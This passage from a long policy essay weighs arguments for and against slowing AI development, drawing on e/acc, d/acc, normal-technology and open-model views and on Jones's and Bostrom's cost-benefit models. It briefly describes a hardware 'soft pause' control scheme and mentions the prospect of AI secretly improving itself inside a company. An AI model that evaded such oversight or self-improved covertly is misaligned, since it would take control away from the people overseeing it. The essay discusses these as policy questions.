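Verdon and Bayeslord have two possible answers. The first is to make the argument conditional by saying that if we want as much intelligence in the universe as possible, we should not insist that it stay human. That is logically sound, but it persuades only people who share the aim, and many people care more about what happens to human beings. The second, which Verdon has also given in interviews, is that cultures that embrace growth will outcompete those that do not. Anyone planning a slowdown has to take this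 seriously. But a brutal dictatorship might also outcompete its rivals, so a prediction about who will win does not show that the winner's aims are good.

Their best argument needs no thermodynamics. Regulators have to rely on simple models of a very complicated society, so they will often be wrong, and it is safer to let many approaches compete. Verdon and Bayeslord support this with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, each competing type *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the population and a fixed growth rate *w*ᵢ. The average growth rate *w̄* then rises at a speed equal to the variance of the individual rates:

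d*w̄*/d*t* = Σ *p*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)²

The more the competitors differ, the faster the average improves, so rules that make them alike would stop the improvement. However, the formula assumes that a failed type does not harm the others. This is true of most start-ups, but people who fear extinction from AI think a single failure could kill everyone. Verdon and Bayeslord reply that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They give no evidence for this, and a conscious successor might still replace humans.

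In spring 2026 Verdon defended e/acc in a debate with Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The debate appeared on a16z's main podcast as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Both men fear that a few companies or governments will control AI. According to MEXC's *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, Verdon thinks the best protection against such a monopoly is fast, broad technological progress. Buterin would rather build particular technologies that make people harder to dominate.

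### Defensive acceleration

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees that technology has made life far better and that even a decade of delay does great harm. But he differs from Andreessen in crediting deliberate choices for successes that he thinks the pursuit of profit alone would not have produced. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to protect it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led governments and companies to fund research.

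He also thinks that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours. He takes extinction seriously and has put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 10%. He also greatly fears tyranny. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey, but robot armies and automated surveillance could let a handful of people rule a country permanently.

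Vitalik Buterin's answer is defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, without giving more power to a central authority. His examples include air filters, fast vaccine production, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read online, though he admits that some technologies are hard to classify. He compares the result to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free and decentralized. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised Buterin for combining ideas that people often think are in tension.

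AI safety researchers objected that if superintelligence is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and someone must also slow down the dangerous ones. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism and answered it in *d/acc* (2025). He would start with legal liability for people who use, offer or build AI, and perhaps also for owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI takes over. If this proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

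Buterin describes how such a "soft pause" might work. Every industrial AI chip would stop running unless it received new digital signatures each week from three international bodies. The signatures would authorize all the chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. Ordinary laptops would not need them. Although Buterin distrusts central power, his scheme would let each of the three bodies shut down every large AI system in the world. He considers it a stopgap, because within five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today.

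He moved further towards slowing in 2026. In February he warned against what Coinspeaker (2026) called the "unchecked speed" of AI development. Coinlive reported that in the debate with Verdon he supported delaying artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by four years but not by four hundred, although he doubted that humanity could choose the slower path. On 8 November, after American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, he wrote that slower growth in computing power seemed "quite net good".

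Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, lists his three reasons. The first is that better algorithms will soon let existing data centres do what larger ones could have done two years earlier, so little is lost. The second is that the world needs the time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological threats. The third is that a year's delay to AI would delay science by much less than a year, because science depends on much besides AI. The first reason also limits the benefits of the slowdown, because better algorithms would bring the dangers sooner.

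Buterin now supports some slowing but rejects a permanent halt. Other people who call for acceleration have reached similar conclusions. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) defended that autumn's pacing proposals with the motto "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

### Progress humanism

Jason Crawford founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes progress studies. He calls his outlook techno-humanism because he values technology for what it does for people. This separates him from Verdon, who values the growth of intelligence whether or not it is human. Crawford expects AI to begin an age as important as the industrial age.

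Crawford also calls himself a "solutionist", a word that Evgeny Morozov had made into an insult. In a 2021 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Crawford explained the term with the example of the chemist William Crookes, who warned in 1898 that the world would face a wheat shortage because natural supplies of nitrogen fertilizer were running out. Crookes told chemists to find a way to take nitrogen from the air, and within fifteen years they were doing it on an industrial scale. Crawford admires Crookes because he neither denied the danger nor gave up on growth.

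Crawford sees safety as part of progress, so a law that makes people safer can be as much a part of it as a good machine. People today are safer from fire, infection and workplace accidents than their ancestors were, and this took deliberate effort. He has described how American factories became less deadly after states passed workers' compensation laws in the 1910s. Employers then had to pay for injuries whoever was at fault, which gave them a reason to make work safer.

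Crawford applied this to AI in 2023. He asked fellow optimists not to dismiss every warning as an attack on progress, and asked people worried about AI to treat the dangers as problems to solve. He also suggested matching rules to the degree of danger, with a ban on technologies that nobody can use safely, licences for those that are safe only in expert hands, and lighter rules for safer ones. He would therefore have to support a ban on superintelligence if he became convinced nobody could control it.

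In the history he draws on, engineers often made boilers, cars and aircraft safe by studying the accidents. But if the first serious failure of an advanced AI could leave no chance to learn from it, developers would have to prevent that failure, and they might need extra time to do so.

### AI as normal technology

Andreessen, Verdon, Buterin and Crawford all expect AI to change the world enormously, as do most people who want to pause it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that a separate group of critics, many of them academics, dismissed both sides as "AI hype".

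Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, developed the most detailed alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity and the internet, which transformed society, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products from them and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can improve very fast while adoption stays slow, because organizations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors at first, and took about forty years to redesign their buildings and production lines around them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis that turned out to miss two-thirds of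 cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safeguards inside the AI model are the best defence against misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but email filters and banks can often catch the fraud later. They therefore prefer what they call resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from many sources. They would support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because doing so would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' security.

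Narayanan and Kapoor decline to estimate the risk of extinction. They argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because we have no record of similar events and no tested theory for calculating the probabilities. This is a reasonable objection to precise figures, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to rule the danger out, and a government still has to decide how much caution to require.

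In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. Both sides agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed a system that could do nearly everything humans can do. This made it clearer that the original thesis, that AI is a normal technology, depends on this not happening. Both sides also agreed that it would be bad if AI rapidly improved itself in secret inside a company, and that governments should watch for this. Narayanan and Kapoor's later research continued to support the thesis. In February 2026, they and their colleagues reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had become much more capable but only slightly more reliable.

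Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI methods to improve quickly, so impressive new abilities do not refute their argument. It is weakest where adoption is easy. An AI company can use a new model for its own research within days, without waiting for hospitals or schools to reorganize. If the main dangers arise where adoption is easy, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection.

Opponents of regulation can cite Narayanan and Kapoor, but neither is a techno-optimist of Andreessen's kind. Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, is about AI products that do not work. They oppose drastic restrictions because they believe these would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

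### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. Many advocates of open models care less about the speed of AI than about who controls it. In October 2023, as governments prepared for the first AI safety summit, more than 1,800 people signed a statement organized by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to believe that only tight, proprietary control can protect society. They argued that open models allow independent researchers to look for flaws and smaller companies to compete.

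They disagree about AI's future. Yann LeCun, one of the signatories and then Meta's chief AI scientist, has dismissed fears of extinction and thinks today's language models will never lead to human-level intelligence. Buterin favours open technology but takes the risk of extinction seriously.

Their strongest argument concerns marginal risk, the extra danger that an open model adds to what people can already do. If a model gives a would-be poisoner only what a search engine would, banning it achieves little. Kapoor, Narayanan and more than twenty colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk in 2024 and found that most existing studies had not done so. Martin Casado and Anjney Midha, partners at a16z, rely on the same idea when they object to comparing open models to nuclear weapons. The test can also count against openness, because nobody can withdraw a published model and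 users can remove its safeguards, so the added risk could become large as models improve.

Casado and Midha describe open source as a business strategy as well as an ideology, so a company's support for it can change. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called open-source AI "the path forward" in 2024. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open.

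People who fear concentrated control do not always oppose slowing AI. In 2023 Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would prefer a monopoly or a ten-year delay for a technology too dangerous to give to everyone. They voted overwhelmingly for the delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not typical of the public, but they are the kind of people who usually defend open technology. Such people have good reason to reject a licensing system that only large companies can afford, but less reason to reject a slowdown that applies equally to everyone.

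### How the camps compare

Some people oppose a pause without belonging to any of these camps. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe should reject one. He thinks the versions most likely to pass would set safety work back, and that the campaign for a pause is making the politics of AI worse.

The six camps disagree even about how powerful AI will become, and several of them would accept some form of restraint.

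| Camp | How powerful AI will be | Risk of catastrophe | Main fear | Restraint it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen and a16z | A universal problem solver | Andreessen calls the idea that AI will choose to kill us a category error | Stagnation and preventable deaths | Laws against harmful uses |
| e/acc | A successor to human intelligence | No figure; trusts competition to produce good outcomes | Central control | Almost none beyond market competition |
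| d/acc | Superintelligence, perhaps within years | About 10% (Buterin) | Extinction or permanent tyranny | Liability, slower growth in computing power, a temporary soft pause |
| Progress humanism | As important as industrialization | Real but solvable; no figure | Losing progress through fear or carelessness | Liability and licences; bans on what nobody can use safely |
| AI as normal technology | Like electricity, over decades | Declines to estimate | Drastic policies that concentrate power | Incident reporting, audits, stronger defences across society |
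| Open models | Divided | Divided; asks how much risk openness adds | Control by a few companies or governments | Rules on use; limits on release if the added risk is shown |

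## Would slowing AI cost lives and growth?

Andreessen's claim that preventing AI is a form of murder is an extreme version of an ordinary economic argument. When a technology arrives late, people miss the benefits they would have had in the meantime. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost of delay. The greatest benefit that optimists expect from AI is longer life, so they usually count the cost in deaths. The full argument has three premises:

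1. Advanced AI would prevent many of the deaths that now happen every year.
2. Slowing AI by a year would postpone this benefit by about a year.
3. The extra year would not make AI safer by enough to make up for those deaths.

If all three premises are true, slowing AI does more harm than good. Andreessen leaves out the premise about safety, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A surgeon who postpones an operation to wait for a scan prolongs the patient's illness, but she may still be right to wait, depending on what the scan might show.

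### How much safety would a year have to buy?

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, so that a year's delay costs 30 million lives. Human extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only them, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points

A fall from 10% to 9.63% would be enough.

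The case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 50% but thinks a year of research wouldn't change it has no reason to wait. Neither does someone who puts the whole risk below 0.37%, because no delay could reduce it by that much. Amodei does have a reason to wait, because he thinks a year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. If the risk of extinction were 10% and a year's work removed a tenth of it, the delay would save 82 million lives on average and lose 30 million.

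The threshold moves with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even fall in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths | 60 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.73 |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 30 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.37 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million lives | 8.2 billion lives | 0.07 |
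| Half of deaths, counted in life-years (10 for each person saved, 40 for each person lost to extinction) | 300 million years | 328 billion years | 0.09 |
| Half of deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 30 million lives | 108.2 billion lives | 0.03 |

Counting life-years lowers the threshold because most people who die are old, and curing one disease would give them less extra time than a typical person has left. If AI reversed ageing, everyone could expect the same long future. Each death during the delay would then mean as many lost life-years as each death in an extinction, and the threshold would return to 0.37.

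Counting future generations lowers it much further. At today's birth rate, 100 billion more people would be born in less than 800 years, and humanity could last far longer.

Slowing AI would also leave the world exposed for longer to other catastrophes that advanced AI might help to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic. If this exposure carries a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, each year of delay has to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a further 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Counting future generations does not lower this extra requirement, because they would be lost in either kind of extinction.

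### Trading growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considered wealth as well as deaths when he asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth.

In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of ending humanity. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors live at the new level for ever. The best point at which to stop is where

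*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans spend about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is now about 6. Jones sets *g* at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and *δ* at 1%. With these values, people should keep using AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

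How rich that is depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Life then becomes more precious only slowly as people grow richer. The best choice in that case is to use AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.

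If γ is 2, the answer is completely different. Measured in units of today's consumption, wellbeing is then

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c*

In Jones's model, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The best choice is to stop using AI after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual extinction risk (*δ*) is 2% instead of 1%, people should not use AI at all, however quickly the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. The ratio of growth to risk (*g*/*δ*) is then only 5, and life is already worth more than that. Jones made up both risk figures to show how much the result depends on them.

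Jones's second model is a single gamble in which either everyone dies at once or AI permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In a more extreme version, the reward is immediate infinite wealth. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
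|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth raises wellbeing only from 6 to 7, which alone would justify a risk of one in seven. But once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would deliver half of this gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. Extra wealth matters less and less to someone who is already rich, whereas a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying from AI.

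Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Many economists use higher values. If those values are right, growth alone justifies a risk of only a few percent, and advances in medicine would have to justify anything larger.

These figures overstate the case against waiting, for two reasons. Jones assumes that the death rate would stay constant without AI, although medicine has been reducing it for centuries. He also compares using AI with never using it. A year's delay gives up only a year of the benefits, so someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than never use AI may still prefer to wait if waiting makes it safer. Jones himself says that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Tom Houlden added the option of delaying to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential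 Risk'* (2024). In 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pause was best under some of his assumptions.

### Nick Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written for more than twenty years about what is lost by delaying technology. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) considers the enormous number of people who could one day live around other stars. Each year that humanity doesn't settle space, energy that could have supported them goes to waste. This seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, at least for utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing.

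Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would use up only about 1% of a billion-year future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

This reasoning depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Someone who cares only about people now alive also has to care about speed, because those people will die if the technology comes too late. Bostrom (2026) explores the implications of this narrower view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something else.

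He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone, then gives people more years on average than never launching it if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

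Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it, and let *r* be the rate at which research reduces the remaining risk. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Above this level of risk, another year of research saves more people than die during the year. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula puts this level at about 19%. The best delay is then eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

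These numbers overstate the harm of waiting. Bostrom sets the death rate at one in 40 a year, which would kill about 200 million people in the first year, more than three times as many as actually die. The average person may have 40 years left, but most of the deaths are decades away. With the actual death rate, the same formula favors launching when the risk falls to about 6%, so someone starting from 20% should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

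The results also depend heavily on how much people care about the distant future. If research makes no progress, Bostrom's basic model favours launching immediately even at a 95% risk of extinction. But if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the model favours never launching at a 50% risk of extinction.

Even so, Bostrom thinks some slowing can be good. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying the system widely. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down for a similar reason. But people have to use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a model in which a pause that teaches researchers nothing only prolongs the danger from existing systems,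 unless computing power grows in the meantime. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He admits that their actual wishes may differ, for instance because they care about their grandchildren. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. He fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

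Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it leaves out future generations. One critic on the forum LessWrong wrote that a view confined to existing people should not guide society's decisions. The reply was that governments already use a much narrower view, since they care little even about living people in other countries. That may describe how governments behave, but it does not justify their behavior. Bostrom himself writes in the introduction to the online version that choosing the best timing overall would require considering other important factors.

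The two papers are consistent, because they consider the interests of different people. They also show why someone's view of future generations can matter more than their optimism. If future people count even slightly, the 2003 paper's conclusion may still hold, because there could be so many of them.

### Has AI raised growth?

Jones assumed, as a thought experiment, that AI would raise growth to 10% a year. So far, AI's effect on growth has been hard to detect. American workers produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Since late 2019 their productivity has grown 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

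AI probably explains only a small part of this improvement. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this accounted for little of the national increase. Total factor productivity, the usual rough measure of innovation, has grown only modestly, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter immigration rules have also raised average productivity by removing workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction.

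Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied nearly 490,000 company earnings calls and found no measurable rise in national productivity from AI, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune. One of them thinks there may already be real gains that official figures cannot capture. The figures also mostly reflect the use of AI as an assistant in existing jobs, so they are weak evidence about systems that could do whole jobs alone.

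Forecasts of how much AI will add to productivity growth vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, according to BMO, a Canadian bank. Researchers at Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.1 points to the same measure and 1.8 points to growth in output per hour. They later cut the second figure to between 1.0 and 1.2. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, but independent economists also disagree. For the coming decade, Daron Acemoglu predicted less than 0.1 points a year for total factor productivity, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with an estimate of 0.7.

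Much of the disagreement concerns what economists call weak links. Most products need many different tasks, and more of one task can rarely make up for too little of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe total output *Y* as

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where *Y*ᵢ is the output of each task and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if machines do every task but one infinitely well. Software, for example, makes up about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would not make the country much richer. In another of Jones's illustrative calculations, described in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), replacing all mental work with AI would raise national output by 19%.

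A 19% gain may not be modest, since over twenty years it would add about 0.9 percentage points a year to an economy that usually grows by 2%. Jones and Tonetti also found that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. To work out which tasks businesses had automated and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a method they call "heroic". In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues past trends, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry.

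Bayesian Investor argues for much faster change in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), with growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because he or she expects automation sooner than Jones does. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the dispute to how seriously each side takes the weak links. If AI can soon do research, run factories and build better robots, few weak links will remain.

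AI's benefits and dangers probably increase together, which matters in deciding whether to slow it. Jones noted in 2023 that a world in which AI greatly raises living standards is also the one in which it seems most likely to threaten human survival. A delay would sacrifice little growth if AI turns out to be weak, and if AI is powerful enough that a delay would mean a large loss, it is also more likely to be dangerous. Someone who expects enormous benefits therefore needs a separate reason to expect little danger.

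### Who would receive the gains?

Andreessen uses an estimate by William Nordhaus to argue that the gains from technology go to the public. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He inferred this from productivity and profits in American business outside farming. He also estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the value at first, then lose about a fifth of their extra profits each year as competitors catch up.

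Andreessen therefore reports the figure correctly, and it supports his view that delaying a useful technology would hurt the public more than the companies.

But AI may differ from the average innovation. Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is low because competitors catch up, and an AI company could stay ahead for longer if it used its best models to build better ones. The figure also covers only profits above the normal return on investment, so company owners receive more than 2.2%. Workers may receive less than before. The Tribune reports that their share of American output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The decline started long before today's AI, but it shows that workers' share can fall while productivity rises.

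### Has AI made people healthier?

If the case for taking large risks depends on longer lives, the most important evidence comes from medicine, where some early results are good. Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in more than 100,000 women. Radiologists who used AI to help read the scans found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer scans to read. Earlier detection often saves lives, but not always, and it takes years to find out whether deaths have fallen.

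AI has also helped design new drugs. In 2025 researchers published a trial of rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a fatal lung disease. Over twelve weeks, lung capacity improved slightly in patients on the highest dose and declined in those who took a placebo. The trial, which had 71 patients, was too small and too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

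Jayatunga and colleagues looked at the wider record in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed the first phase of human testing, which mainly checks safety, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four of ten succeeded, about the usual rate. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing safe molecules than at finding out what causes a disease.

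How many lives would be lost by slowing AI depends on why medicine is slow. New drugs typically spend years in clinical trials and most of them fail, which people often cite as a reason the number would be small. But if every drug needs eight years of trials, a cure discovered a year later still reaches patients a year later, and just as many people die because of the delay. Fewer die only if something other than AI limits how soon cures arrive. For example, if AI already proposes more drugs than hospitals can test, a better model will not bring cures much sooner. Buterin's case for slower growth in computing power rests partly on the assumption that such a limit exists. If a year's delay to AI delayed medicine by only three months, the break-even figure of 0.37 percentage points would fall to about 0.09.

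Some diseases still kill many people even though doctors already know how to prevent and treat them cheaply. Malaria, for example, killed about 600,000 people in 2023. More capable AI might help governments and charities deliver bed nets and medicines, but money, roads and trained health workers matter more.

Amodei offered the best reply to this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He accepted that experiments and trials would limit how fast medicine could advance, so he predicted that AI would make biology about ten times faster, not a thousand times. He also argued that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any effect. If AI designed much better drugs, trials could be shorter. This is plausible for some diseases, but better drugs would shorten trials less for ageing or dementia prevention, where researchers may have to wait years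 to see whether a treatment has worked.

The cost also depends on which AI systems a slowdown covers. A pause on large general models could exempt specialized scientific tools such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Optimists can fairly answer that they expect the greatest advances to come from general systems that plan and carry out research by themselves, and that a pause would delay these systems.

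In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones adds that weak links hold back AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner. A new drug helps patients only after researchers, regulators, manufacturers and doctors have all done their work, whereas a criminal who uses AI to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory needs to find only one weak point. If Jones is right, a short delay would cause fewer deaths than the simple calculation implies, and it could save many lives if people used the time to repair those weak points.

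## Would a slowdown work, or would it help rivals and large companies?

Slowing AI development would give society more time to prepare for advanced AI, but many opponents doubt that an attempt would succeed. They expect another company or China to carry on, or progress to catch up as soon as a pause ends. Others think a slowdown would work but would block useful inventions or shield the biggest companies from competition. Some of these objections apply only if one company or country slows down alone, while others would apply even to a worldwide slowdown.

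### Would someone else build it anyway?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think humanity has little choice about which technologies it develops. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilization to a stream that runs down into a valley and reaches the bottom even if people put barriers in its way.

Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently at almost the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues conclude that once the necessary earlier discoveries exist, someone will soon take the next step. They estimate that enough computing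 power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, disagrees that technology follows a fixed path. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she believes would be valuable but that people have held back out of caution or for ethical reasons. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different species until they had written safety guidelines. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A for about three decades, although the bacterium kills some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful discoveries can also go undeveloped when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed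 bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Barnett and colleagues anticipate some of these cases. Countries could give up nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, and human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They think restraint fails when a technology, such as nuclear weapons, quickly brings an overwhelming economic or military advantage. Most of Grace's cases do not meet this condition, so they are weak evidence about AI.

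Covid vaccines are a closer comparison. Moderna designed its vaccine in January 2020, and countries lost many lives and enormous sums of money each month without one. Western governments still waited until December for the results of large trials, but Russia approved its own vaccine in August, before such trials had finished. Governments can therefore delay even an extremely valuable technology, but it is hard to get all of them to do so.

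Nuclear weapons also support the inevitability argument less than they seem to. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. A treaty against their spread, American security guarantees and controls on nuclear materials helped keep the number down.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They also urge readers to help "accelerate" automation, which makes sense only if human choices affect its speed. If people can speed AI up, they can presumably slow it down too. Grace suspects that people often mistakenly assume that if nobody can stop AI for ever, nobody can delay it for any useful length of time.

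Other critics reject the determinism itself. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that it ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. Even if every technology eventually arrives, the order could matter a great deal, for instance if defences against engineered viruses came before the tools to design such viruses.

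The aluminium and telephone cases show that one inventor who holds back delays a technology very little. If Bell had not invented the telephone, Gray would have. This is a good reason not to expect much from a pause by a single AI company, and some reason to doubt that a ban could last forever. It is a much weaker argument against a rule that binds every developer, because such a rule would have stopped Gray as well as Bell.

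### How far behind is China?

An American law could bind every American developer but not those in China, so even Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down on their own.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model, which is Chinese, trails the best closed ones by six to seven months on cybersecurity skills, which matter for one of the main dangers.

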